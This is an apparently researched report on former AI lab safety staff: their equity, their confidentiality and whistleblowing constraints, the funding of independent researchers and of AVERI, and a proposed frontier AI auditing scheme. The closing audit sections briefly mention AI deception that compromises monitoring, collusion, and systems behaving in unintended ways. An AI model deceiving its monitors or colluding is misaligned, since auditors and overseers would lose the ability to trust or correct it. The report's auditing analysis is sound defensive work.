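The rules for tender offers favour people who stayed for years. Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, has about $700,000 in vested shares, which he described as a huge proportion of his net worth. He told Roytburg (2026, *‘I’m just stuck’*) that he can't sell until OpenAI has listed and its lock-up has ended. This is probably because OpenAI has required people to hold their units for two years before selling in a tender offer. Ho isn't a safety researcher, and he left to start a company that sells training data to labs. A safety researcher who resigned after eight months would presumably face the same wait, but without a company to provide income.

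Coxon left Anthropic without any equity. He resigned in September 2026 after four months, two months before his first equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told Mills. The value of his grant isn't public. It may have been large, given Anthropic's valuation, but he would have earned only a small part of it by staying two more months.

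Mills noted that other AI researchers who resigned over safety had done so after years of work, presumably with vested stock. Kokotajlo is a closer comparison, though he stood to lose equity he had already earned, while Coxon gave up equity he had not yet earned. Coxon could also afford the loss more easily than the headline suggests, because he still owns equity in OpenAI, his former employer.

His departure shows how much a former employee can now say in public. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that he wrote a post saying neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that it reached 159 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade, but added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Current Anthropic staff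 can apparently describe the danger in very strong terms, but it is much less clear whether they could also call their employer irresponsible and keep their jobs.

### Confidentiality, non-competes and whistleblowing

Former employees released from a non-disparagement clause still can't disclose everything they know. The clause restricts opinions, even those based entirely on public facts, while the confidentiality agreements that staff sign when they join restrict information. Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit papers but remained bound by the agreement he had signed on his first day. Confidentiality agreements can cover unreleased models, research methods and internal discussions, and they still apply after the job ends.

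Confidentiality obligations leave the public complaints of former staff short on specifics. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* made this point about the open letter of June 2024, and found only one specific complaint in the New York Times report on it. Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Some OpenAI staff believed that this version contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. Microsoft said that the tests had used no OpenAI models. Readers can't tell who is right because the relevant records are confidential.

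Confidentiality also makes vague criticism hard to interpret. A former employee who says only that a lab's culture is reckless may know of an incident they can't describe, or may have nothing specific in mind. Coxon was unusually clear, telling Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors but was worried about what competition would lead it to do later.

Non-compete clauses, which stop people from joining a rival for a time after they leave, matter less to independent researchers. They are void in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. OpenAI used to penalise people in tender offers if they had joined competitors, which put similar pressure on them without forbidding anything. English courts will enforce a non-compete that goes no further than necessary to protect a legitimate business interest. According to press reports in 2025,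 Google DeepMind had used such clauses for some of its AI staff in Britain, for up to a year and in some cases with pay.

A non-compete clause wouldn't normally stop someone from writing essays about AI policy. Depending on its wording, it could cause trouble for a researcher who wants to advise another lab or start an organisation that sells safety testing. A paid year away from rivals might give someone time and money for research, but if they formally remain an employee during that year, the employer can still restrict what they publish.

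Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures that a contract would otherwise forbid. Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who advised the signatories of the 2024 letter without charge, told the New York Times that such laws typically covered reports of illegal activity. Many risks that worry safety staff aren't illegal. For example, a lab that releases a model after hurried testing may have broken no law.

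California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly fills this gap. Developers of frontier models may not punish covered employees, or use contracts to silence them, when those employees have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report concerns and monthly updates on their reports.

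SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Adler's old job would probably qualify, Campbell's might, and Coxon's probably wouldn't, because he trained models. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues who can investigate, but not an essay or an interview with a journalist. It also doesn't expressly cover people who have already left, so it is safest to use it before resigning. For independent researchers, SB 53 is therefore mostly useful for reports they made in their last months at the lab. Their public writing still depends on the contracts they signed.

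### Criticising a company while owning part of it

Former staff who keep their shares gain when the lab's value rises, which can bias their writing in different directions depending on the topic. Strict regulation might reduce a lab's profits, so shareholders have a reason not to push for it. A warning that AI will soon be enormously powerful might raise the share price, because investors can read it as good news. Brundage resigned partly to make such warnings more credible, but resigning removes only part of the conflict of interest for someone who keeps their shares.

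For most writers, the direct financial incentive is tiny. If a writer holds $1 million of shares in a company worth $965 billion, an essay would have to wipe almost $10 billion off the company's value to cost the writer $10,000, and very few essays do that. Advisers who help a government write rules for the whole industry have more influence over the price, so their shares matter more. Both groups also face a subtler risk of bias, because people like to think well of what they own.

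Sometimes the shares make a critic more believable. The day after he left OpenAI, Ho publicly advised his former colleagues to sell if they could, because he thought the valuation could plausibly fall by half. Since he couldn't sell his own shares, he stood to lose if investors agreed with him. Someone who owns a rival's shares could instead gain from the criticism. Coxon had given up his Anthropic equity when he criticised Anthropic, but he still held OpenAI's. He attacked both companies, so this is weak grounds for suspecting him. A job at a rival raises the same concern. Fortune (2025) reported that twelve former OpenAI employees were seeking to join a court case against OpenAI, and one of them now works at Anthropic.

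Former staff also depend on their old company to sell their shares, because until it goes public it decides when they may sell, how much and in what order. OpenAI has promised to include former staff in share sales, but it still sets the terms of each one. A former employee who expects to need cash next year therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if nobody there would punish them.

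Selling everything would solve both problems most cleanly, but Ho shows that it can be impossible, and it can also be very expensive. Someone who sold $1 million of Anthropic shares in April at the price Augment reports would have missed a rise to about $2.7 million by the end of May, ignoring dilution. Independent researchers have no salary, so the missed gain could mean two years of work instead of five. But Ho may be right that the price will fall, and people whose income already depends on interest in AI have good reason not to keep their savings in it too. Sellers also have to be careful about timing. Once a company has listed, insider-trading law limits what recent leavers may do with confidential knowledge, and a critic who sells just before publishing a damaging essay will look dishonest even if the timing was a coincidence.

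Disclosure is much easier than selling, and people who can't sell can still disclose. Newton begins his column by telling readers that his fiancé works at Anthropic, so they know about the conflict before they reach the argument. But if a former employee writes only "I own shares in OpenAI", readers can't tell whether the stake is worth $20,000 or $5 million. Kokotajlo's statement was more useful because he gave both the amount and its share of his wealth. Most people would understandably rather not publish that, and a rough range would be almost as useful.

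Donating shares removes the personal gain, though perhaps not all of the bias. Someone who has sold shares to donate the money, as Ngo did, has no further stake in their price, but someone who has only promised to donate shares later still wants the price to rise for the charity's sake.

Refusing equity altogether, as Coxon effectively did, persuades outsiders most easily because it costs the most. It would be a bad general rule, though, because only people with other savings could afford to speak. The value of the forfeited shares also goes to the remaining shareholders, including the people the critic criticises, rather than to anyone working on safety.

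For someone who writes essays, disclosing the stake and its rough size is probably enough. People who audit labs or advise governments on regulating them should do more, because their decisions can move the price and others rely on their judgment without being able to check it. They should sell as much as they can at the first opportunity, and stay out of decisions about that company until they have sold.

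## Who pays for the work?

Former lab staff who can't live on the proceeds of their shares need a donor, a fellowship, clients or paying readers. Brundage has published more about his funding than anyone else in the group, largely because he now runs a nonprofit that has to raise money in public. Adler and Ngo don't seem to have explained how they support themselves. The best evidence on what a solo researcher can raise therefore comes from grants to people who aren't known for having worked at a lab.

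### Grants to individuals

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this large funder of AI safety work chooses recipients. The fund advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on where to give his money. For the 2025 round it recruited twelve evaluators, who each estimated how much good an extra dollar to each applicant would do, then revised their estimates after discussion with the others. Tallinn similarly estimated how much he valued following each evaluator's advice. The fund's software combined these numbers into suggested grants, which Tallinn could adjust before making the final decision.

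The fund expected to recommend $10–20 million in grants but recommended $34.33 million. Three of the grants went to research led by individual alignment researchers: $202,000 for James Payor, $230,000 for David Lorell and $258,000 for John Wentworth. All three were for "general support", so the fund apparently let the researchers choose their topics.

None of the three received the money directly. Lightcone Infrastructure, a charity, took in the grants for Lorell and Wentworth, and the Good Forever Foundation did the same for Payor. This arrangement is called fiscal sponsorship. An existing charity receives and administers money for someone who has no charity of their own, usually for a percentage. US tax rules make it hard for donors to give to individuals directly. A private foundation needs advance approval from the IRS for many grants to individuals, and a donor-advised fund, a charitable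 account from which many rich people give, effectively can't pay a person at all. A former lab employee who wants philanthropic money therefore usually needs a charity's cooperation before they can start.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund pays some of its money before a funding round ends, as "speculation grants". Payor's was $210,000, slightly more than the evaluators eventually recommended for him. For its 2026 round, in which it expects to distribute $20–40 million, the fund guarantees consideration only to applicants who have won a speculation grant. The early money helps someone who has just lost a salary, but applicants have to make their case twice, first for the speculation grant and then in the main round.

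Other grants to individuals have been much smaller. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations, and a small committee chooses the recipients. The fund's *December 2021* (2021) lists a $20,000 grant to David Reber to free up time over nine and a half months so that he could read about AI safety and find mentors. It also lists $30,000 for an unnamed safety researcher. Because some grants are anonymous, a person's absence from a public list is weak evidence that they received no money, and a former lab employee might have good reasons to keep a grant private.

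Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is a much larger philanthropic funder. It has allocated more than $4 billion since 2014, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). One grant it made under its old name would suit many people leaving a lab. It recommended $52,500 for Michael Page, who had just finished a fellowship at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, to work on several short projects while he explored different careers. Its reason was his expertise in forecasting and AI policy, so it mainly based the decision on the person. Individuals can still apply. Coefficient Giving's AI governance programme invited them to send in ideas by January 25, 2026, according to its listing *Request for Proposals*.

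None of the seven people described at the start appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list, and neither do AVERI or Campbell's employer, Eleos. Organisations founded by other former lab staff do, and they raised far more than the solo researchers. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo set up after leaving OpenAI, got $2,035,000. Palisade Research, directed by Jeffrey Ladish, who once worked on security at Anthropic, got $1,133,000. METR, which measures what AI models can do and was founded by Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI, got $548,000.

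Matching pledges make up $928,000 of Palisade's grant and $428,000 of METR's. Tallinn pays these only as each organisation raises money from other donors. The fund introduced them partly to make recipients less dependent on it. The solo researchers received none, perhaps because one person has little time to run a fundraising campaign.

### What a solo grant buys

No former lab employee seems to have published an itemized budget. The table below starts from Payor's actual grant of $202,000, but every other figure is an assumption. It treats the grant as one year's funding for one self-employed person in California, though the fund doesn't state how long the grant lasts, and "research led by" Payor could mean that it also pays other people.

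| Item | Cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | | $202,000 |
| Fiscal sponsor's fee, 8 percent | $16,000 | $186,000 |
| Computing and software | $12,000 | $174,000 |
| Income and self-employment tax, one third of what is left | $58,000 | $116,000 |
| Health insurance | $10,000 | $106,000 |

The stipend is $174,000 before tax, which leaves the researcher about $106,000 to live on. The tax is this high partly because self-employed Americans pay both the employer's and the employee's contributions to Social Security and Medicare, about 15 percent of most of their earnings. If the sponsor hired the researcher instead, the employer's contributions would come out of the same grant.

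Many people could live well on this, but it would be a steep pay cut for someone used to a lab's salary and shares. It includes no pension contributions or paid leave, and it stops when the grant ends. A careful researcher would save some of it to cover gaps between grants.

The cost estimate for computing is the one most likely to be badly wrong. A policy writer might spend a few hundred dollars a year on it, while someone who trains models or runs large tests could spend their whole grant. API credits are therefore worth much more to a former evaluator like Adler than to someone who writes about regulation.

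### Fellowships, readers and clients

Roots of Progress names Adler among the writers on its site but lists no stipend for him. Its programmes include a "Blog-Building Intensive" and an "Audience-Building Intensive", which sound more like training than financial support. They probably help him reach readers, but there is no evidence that they cover his living expenses. Campbell's fellowship there began while OpenAI employed her, so it could hardly have been her main income either. Ball's post at the Foundation for American Innovation has no published stipend, though the think tank got $777,000 from Tallinn's 2025 round. Money from the same few donors can therefore reach a writer through a fellowship without the writer applying to them.

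Adler's newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, doesn't seem to earn anything from subscriptions. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists it as weekly, with 30 issues and "Only free issues". The entry appears to date from early 2026, so he may have added a paid tier since. Reletter also offers to help advertisers contact him, but it does the same for other newsletters, and nothing suggests that he sells adverts.

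A writer on Substack, which Adler uses, keeps roughly $100 a year from a reader who pays $10 a month, after the platform's cut and card fees. Matching the $174,000 stipend in the table would take about 1,700 paying readers. Some writers manage this, but usually by putting some of their best work behind a paywall. A paywall would shut out some of the readers Adler most wants, because he writes about what governments and companies should do. Subscribers can't veto a post, but they can leave if they get bored, which rewards alarming news over careful research.

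Nobody in the group seems to have published their speaking or consulting fees. Clients choose the questions, many expect confidentiality, and the work often lasts only weeks. A consultant who needs a client's permission to publish is again subject to something like a lab's publication review, though only for that project.

Organisations have developed rules for this problem that a solo consultant could copy. In *Our funding*, Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, lists paid and joint projects with Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, as well as governments and investment firms. The institute asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it could publish, and it favours projects whose results it can release. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that donors don't subsidise its clients. It also promises to disclose research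 sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to its data.

These rules would be harder for an individual to keep. Epoch can turn down a lab because it has donors, but a solo consultant with one big client might lose half their income by refusing that client.

### Savings and other people's shares

None of these researchers seems to have said that they live on savings from their lab years, though it would be natural to assume that most do. Ngo is the only one who has described selling shares, and he did so to donate the money.

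Researchers who can afford to live on their savings don't have to please a funder or write progress reports, but they can do this only until the money runs out. If most independent critics funded themselves, the public would hear mainly from the richest ones.

Current and former lab employees also fund other people's independent work. Epoch AI lists $100,000 from Girish Sastry, a former OpenAI policy researcher, for research on robotics, and $200,000 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed from its Superalignment team in 2024, for a trial of a new benchmark. Aschenbrenner's money came through Manifund, a platform that lets selected people choose grants without a committee. Wealth from the labs can therefore fund research on them without any company deciding where the money goes.

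### From one person's plan to a $13 million budget

When Brundage left OpenAI, he had never started a nonprofit. He asked to hear from possible cofounders and from organisations that might host "a semi-autonomous new effort". Being hosted would have spared him some of the paperwork and legal work.

Halcyon Futures, a nonprofit that also runs a venture capital fund, specialises in people at this stage. Its founder, Mike McCormick, came from a venture capital firm that managed more than $1 billion, according to MATS's *Mike McCormick*. In Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures*, the organisation says it makes grants, advises leaders on career changes and incubates new nonprofits and companies. Its support can also include introductions to cofounders, help with operations and a Halcyon representative on the board, according to the grants directory Granted AI. McCormick says in *Halcyon Futures* that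 in two years the organisation had helped founders launch more than 20 organisations and raise over $300 million in further funding. Nobody has checked these totals independently, and the organisations might have raised much of the money without Halcyon's help.

Halcyon reportedly gave Brundage a grant about a year before AVERI's launch to work out and start his next project. Neither side seems to have published the amount or terms. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage lists Halcyon first among the institute's donors and McCormick as a board member. The other donors he names are Fathom, Coefficient Giving, Geoff Ralston, Craig Falls, the Good Forever Foundation, the AI Underwriting Company, Sympatico Ventures, and "several non-executive employees and alums" of frontier labs. He adds that no donor supplied a majority of the money as of January 2026, but he doesn't present this as a rule, so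 one large grant could change it.

Kahn reported that AVERI had by then raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which was meant to cover 14 staff for two years. That works out at about $464,000 per person per year, which has to cover benefits, payroll taxes, computing, travel, legal advice and all other expenses as well as salary. The per-person figure is more than twice Payor's grant. This may be partly because AVERI has to recruit people whom labs also want. Kahn notes that few people have both the technical and the governance knowledge that auditing needs, and that the companies they would audit often tempt them away with lucrative offers.

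At AVERI's planned rate of spending, $7.5 million would pay for 14 people for about 14 months. The launch post names only seven staff, including Brundage. If costs are proportional to headcount, the same money would pay for seven people for a little over two years. AVERI was therefore in no immediate danger of running out of money, but it needed another $5.5 million to grow as planned, and it would have to start raising money for a third year well before the second ended.

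AVERI also can't easily earn its own income. Brundage told Kahn that it is a think tank and isn't trying to sign up large companies as audit customers. Selling audits to labs would make AVERI financially dependent on the companies whose safety claims it wants outsiders to check. Relying on donations avoids this conflict, but AVERI will need them indefinitely.

Several of AVERI's donors have their own interests in auditing. One of them, the AI Underwriting Company, insures against AI risks, and Brundage told Kahn that it values audits as a check on whether companies follow the standards it writes. This interest is fairly healthy because an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk, as TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026) also points out. AVERI's case for auditing may well be right, but the company would also gain if governments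 or large customers came to expect audited AI, because more firms might then want its insurance.

Brundage says lab staff donate because they "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He has an obvious reason to describe them this way, and they may have other motives, such as guilt or a wish to see rivals audited too. It seems significant that AVERI specified non-executive staff, since a gift from a lab's chief executive would look much more like a gift from the lab.

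### What the labs offer

In 2024, OpenAI offered Brundage money, API credits and early access to models. He put off answering until he had colleagues, so that they could decide together whether the extra work the offer made possible was worth being less independent.

By January 2026, AVERI was avoiding cash from frontier developers but had received API credits from six of them for testing, according to TBPN Digest's machine-written summary of an interview with Brundage. His launch post, published two weeks before the interview, says that five companies had offered credits: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. Another company may have joined in between, or the summary may be wrong. The post is the better source for the number, though it doesn't say how many offers AVERI had accepted. Nobody has published the value of the credits, and the post doesn't mention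 early access.

It makes sense to treat credits differently from cash. Credits can't pay a salary, so nobody's job depends on them directly, and with five offers, losing one matters less. If a company withdrew its credits after an embarrassing result, AVERI could also buy access to its released models at the normal price. Early access would create much stronger dependence, because only OpenAI can provide its unreleased models. An institute that built its research around such access would have good reason to avoid offending the company that provided it.

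Labs also give to pooled funds. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which supports alignment research around the world. The institute says the project began in July 2025 with more than £15 million and had reached £27 million when it announced its first 60 recipients. Its backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Halcyon and several public bodies. If the labs have no veto over individual grants, a recipient owes very little to any one of them. A former employee might reasonably accept money from this pool while refusing money directly from their old company.

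### Dependence on a few funders

Critics could fairly object that these researchers have only changed who they depend on for money. Few large funders care about catastrophic risks from AI, and they often support the same organizations. Coefficient Giving has supplied about $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in donations for which Epoch AI gives a figure. It also funds AVERI. The Good Forever Foundation donates to AVERI and was the charity that received Payor's grant. Funds that look separate may also draw on the same source. When the Long-Term Future Fund was short of money, it applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $1–1.5 million, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021).

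The people who judge applications also belong to a small community and often know the applicants. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), were among the evaluators in Tallinn's 2025 round, in which MIRI got $1,607,000. Their track of six evaluators contributed only $46,000 of this, so there is little sign that they steered money to MIRI. The fund tried to widen its range of opinion by giving a separate track to evaluators concerned with fairness. They directed $1.8 million, which was about 5 percent of the total and less than the fund had planned.

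Some of these donors also have financial ties to the labs. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune has paid for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, invested in the same round. Researchers who refuse a lab's money may therefore still take grants from people who have profited from one.

The main reply is that a donor has much less power than an employer. OpenAI could delay or block a paper before anyone outside saw it. A foundation that dislikes a paper can usually only decline the next application, after the paper is public. Employers also control promotions, access to colleagues and often the sale of shares. A researcher with several donors can lose one and keep working, as AVERI presumably could.

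This reply is right about censorship, but it doesn't address selection. Funders don't need to give instructions if they choose people who already agree with them. Someone who left a lab convinced that the risks were exaggerated would probably find it harder to get a grant from this group, and might never write the paper that a donor could object to. AVERI says that no donor supplies a majority of its funding, but one donor could still provide 49 percent, and eight donors with similar views might all lose interest in auditing at once.

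AVERI's launch post implies a board made up of Brundage, Max Henderson and Halcyon's McCormick. The board of a US charity can normally dismiss its director, so McCormick has more influence over Brundage than Halcyon's donations alone would give him. Main early backers often have a board seat, though, and nothing suggests that he has interfered with the research.

How much a researcher relies on this circle also depends on their subject. Timnit Gebru, who led work on the ethics of AI at Google and left in 2020 in a dispute over a research paper, founded the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. The Ford Foundation's *General Support* lists a $1.25 million grant to the institute for January 2025 to September 2026, under the topic of civil and human rights. The institute studies present harms such as discrimination, which interest many older foundations. Researchers who want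 to study how an AI system might escape human control have fewer places to apply for funding.

Funders' views probably affect which topics people study, and who can afford to study them, more than they affect a particular paper's findings. A researcher can reduce the problem by raising money from donors who disagree and by disclosing amounts as well as names. Epoch relies on a single funder far more than AVERI reports doing, but so far readers can check only Epoch's figures. That may change, because US charities have to make their annual tax returns public. The returns show what a charity pays its leaders and usually the size of its largest gifts, though the charity may remove the donors' names. Adler and Ngo, as private individuals, don't have to publish anything.

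## What did Miles Brundage do between leaving OpenAI and launching his institute?

Brundage published his research plans before his last day at OpenAI, October 25, 2024. He launched his institute, AVERI, on January 15, 2026. In the nearly fifteen months between, he wrote essays, made a public bet on AI progress, advised several research organisations and, in 2025, cofounded AVERI.

### The topics he announced

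In his farewell post, Brundage listed six research topics and expected to narrow them to one or two after a few months of exploring.

- Measuring and forecasting AI progress. He thought that commercial and academic incentives both skewed the existing work. He also wanted to learn from cases such as COVID why governments treat some dangers as urgent and ignore others.
- Regulating the safety and security of frontier AI. He expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of posing catastrophic risks within a few years. That left little time to build new institutions, so he wanted to use existing legal powers and laws that had already passed.
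- Economic effects. He thought that AI could make a comfortable early retirement easily affordable within years, if governments shared out the gains. He wanted to compare ways of taxing it, such as a tax on robots or on computing power.
- Speeding up beneficial uses. He found "AI for good" projects well-intentioned but inefficient, and worried about a growing gap between free and paid models.
- Compute governance, which means using control over advanced chips as a policy tool. Chips are easier to detect and count than software, and very few companies can make them.
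- "AI grand strategy", or the overall plan for handling the technology. One of his ideas was to give a group of countries a veto over very large uses of computing power. He admitted that this topic might turn out to be vacuous.

Brundage planned to do advocacy as well as research, because he thought some good ideas lacked only political will. He gave the example of Congress properly funding the US AI Safety Institute.

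Brundage had already touched on AVERI's subject in the post. In a few sentences about regulation, he discussed how a company could prove that its systems were safe without giving away valuable or dangerous secrets. He compared this with arms control, where countries struggle to show that they are keeping an agreement without revealing their weapons.

### The topics he dropped

Early in 2025 Brundage published a list of important subjects he wouldn't work on that year and invited other people to take them up. He said deciding what to leave out had been the hardest part of planning his work after OpenAI. He explained that he had left out all of these subjects because his skills and knowledge suited other problems better.

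One of these subjects was making people feel how urgent the situation was. He thought most people he talked to in journalism, civil society and government were still far from appreciating the urgency, and that even some staff at frontier companies believed they were just building cool products. He suggested demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, documentaries, and science fiction written with expert help. Dropping the subject was surprising, because a few months earlier he had called urgency one of the areas where he was most excited to be independent. He probably meant to leave mass persuasion to others and keep making the case to policymakers himself.

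He also set aside AI agents, which he thought needed an equivalent of stop lights and railroad tracks. The infrastructure he considered essential included personhood credentials, the subject of Adler's last project at OpenAI. He set aside AI literacy as well. He knew of no company that had published evidence that its interface helped people judge when to rely on a model's answers. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's automatic summary of the post, he also set aside the economic disruption that AI may cause, which would mean he had largely given up one of his six topics within months.

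The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, was a partial exception. By then he had written two essays about it, one with Dean Ball, and planned to write more without giving it his full attention. He thought American companies and the Trump administration might kill or gut the law, or the EU might implement it as it stood and drive some AI companies out of Europe. He wanted people to work on a third possible outcome, a bargain between the US and the EU. The EU could repeal the parts that American companies hated most, such as those on copyright, or accept compliance with a private standard backed by the US government.

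The second version of the bargain would need a private standard that governments trusted. No such standard existed for frontier AI, and AVERI later set out to help write one.

### The bet with Gary Marcus

On December 30, 2024, Brundage made a public bet about AI progress with Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on, most of which Marcus had proposed in earlier essays. If AI can do at least eight of them by that date, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

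The first four tasks are things that an ordinary adult might manage:

- following the plot of a new film
- answering questions about a new novel
- writing short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learning almost any new video game within hours

Two more tasks need professional skill: writing legal briefs without made-up cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The last four are writing Pulitzer-level books, writing Oscar-level screenplays, making Nobel-level scientific discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so it has to do at least two of these last four even if it does all the others.

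A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible at modest cost, even if nobody has done it by then. The two men set modest cost at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. They left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

Brundage's side of his bet with Gary Marcus makes financial sense only if he thinks he has at least a 91 percent chance of winning ($20,000 divided by $22,000). But the odds are weaker evidence of his confidence than they seem, because both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins. If Brundage loses, he mainly loses the right to choose the charity. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning.

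The bet is still open. Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. The Metaculus forecast is too old to show who is ahead now, and the result may not come until well into 2028 because the judges can take months.

The bet was a good use of his independence, because it would have looked like hype from an OpenAI employee. Brundage also said in the post that he wasn't sure such rapid progress was ideal and that he wanted "brakes" in place.

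### Advisory posts

Brundage took on several part-time roles. According to IFP's *Miles Brundage*, he is a non-resident senior fellow at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy. He advises Epoch AI and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. He also belongs to the AI Policy and Governance Working Group and to the AI Governance Forum at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national security think tank. MATS's *Miles Brundage* lists the same roles except the working group. Both profiles describe him as head of AVERI, so they don't show when he took up each post.

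None of these organisations seems to have published his terms or pay. A non-resident fellow typically writes an occasional report under the think tank's name. An adviser comments on drafts and research plans, and a forum member attends meetings where people from government, companies and research discuss proposals, often in private. Such roles tend to take a few days a month or less and leave people free to publish what they like elsewhere. They give someone without an employer some of what colleagues would provide, such as criticism before publication and introductions to officials.

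Brundage's work as a fellow at IFP is about how governments can speed up beneficial AI and make society more resilient, one of his original six topics. IFP's page for him features *Operation Patchlight*, an August 2025 report on using advanced AI to give defenders an advantage over attackers in cybersecurity.

### Founding AVERI

When Brundage announced AVERI's launch in January 2026, he called it "the non-profit I cofounded last year" without giving a month, so his strictly independent period was shorter than fifteen months. The institute had changed direction several times before the public heard of it, because the technology and the organisations around it were changing so quickly.

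AVERI, short for the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, aims to make outside audits of frontier developers effective and universal, but it doesn't want to become the main auditor. Brundage told Kahn that accounting firms, testing firms or startups could do this work. The institute plans a few pilot audits to show that outside audits can work.

The rest of AVERI's work is helping to write standards, building tools for auditors, and looking for policies that would increase demand for audits without encouraging firms to produce large numbers of bad ones. Some of its staff contributed to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard. Brundage called AEF-1 a "bronze standard" and wanted a more demanding one that tells auditors and companies in detail what to do.

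Brundage expected some of the demand for audits to come from private companies. Large businesses might refuse to buy unaudited models, and insurers might refuse to cover them. Investors have a reason to care about audits too, especially if the labs go public. Brundage thought shareholders might sue if a listed lab had hired no auditors and an AI failure then hurt its share price.

His case for auditing doesn't depend on believing that AI could kill everyone. He pointed out that industries had grown up to make electrical goods and online payments safe, built by people who weren't predicting human extinction. He also asked several AI systems to score the outside scrutiny that different technologies receive. They scored AI far below technologies that could kill far fewer people in a single incident. He warned readers not to take the details seriously, which is sensible because the AI systems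 also invented the scoring methods.

The historical cases in the auditing paper he published the same day are better evidence. The US did not require companies to get approval for new drugs until after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation is a more hopeful example because industry leaders campaigned for the 1926 law that introduced some federal certification. They thought air travel needed safety standards to reach its commercial potential. But governments raised those standards significantly only after disasters such as the 1956 Grand Canyon collision.

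### What counts as an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) has 48 authors, including Adler and Girish Sastry, another former OpenAI researcher, as well as staff from METR, Epoch AI and several universities. None listed a frontier lab as their affiliation. Three work for Fathom or the AI Underwriting Company, which both fund AVERI. Authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim, so the long list is better evidence of wide consultation than of consensus.

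In a frontier AI audit, as the paper defines it, outsiders verify a company's specific claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both activities must be rigorous and require "deep, secure access to non-public information". This excludes most outside testing of AI, since most testers get only the access that ordinary users have.

By "frontier" the authors mean general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk:

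- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- systems that behave in ways nobody intended
- theft of or tampering with models and data
- harms that emerge from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence

They also think auditors should examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about everything else. They call this an "abstraction error". An auditor might test the well-behaved public product and never see a riskier model that staff use internally. The company might change a filter or add a tool after the test. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, for example when software lets a model take a long series of actions by itself. A company can also protect its public service well but store its models carelessly, so that a thief could run them without safeguards.

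### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits can't all be equally thorough, and readers need to know how much to trust each one. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much access auditors get and how much they must take on the company's word.

With black-box access, auditors can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model works inside. White-box access gives them full access, including to the weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model.

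| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
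| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Grey-box access to the main systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; interviews across teams | Problems in areas they didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
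| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent audit teams | Completely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

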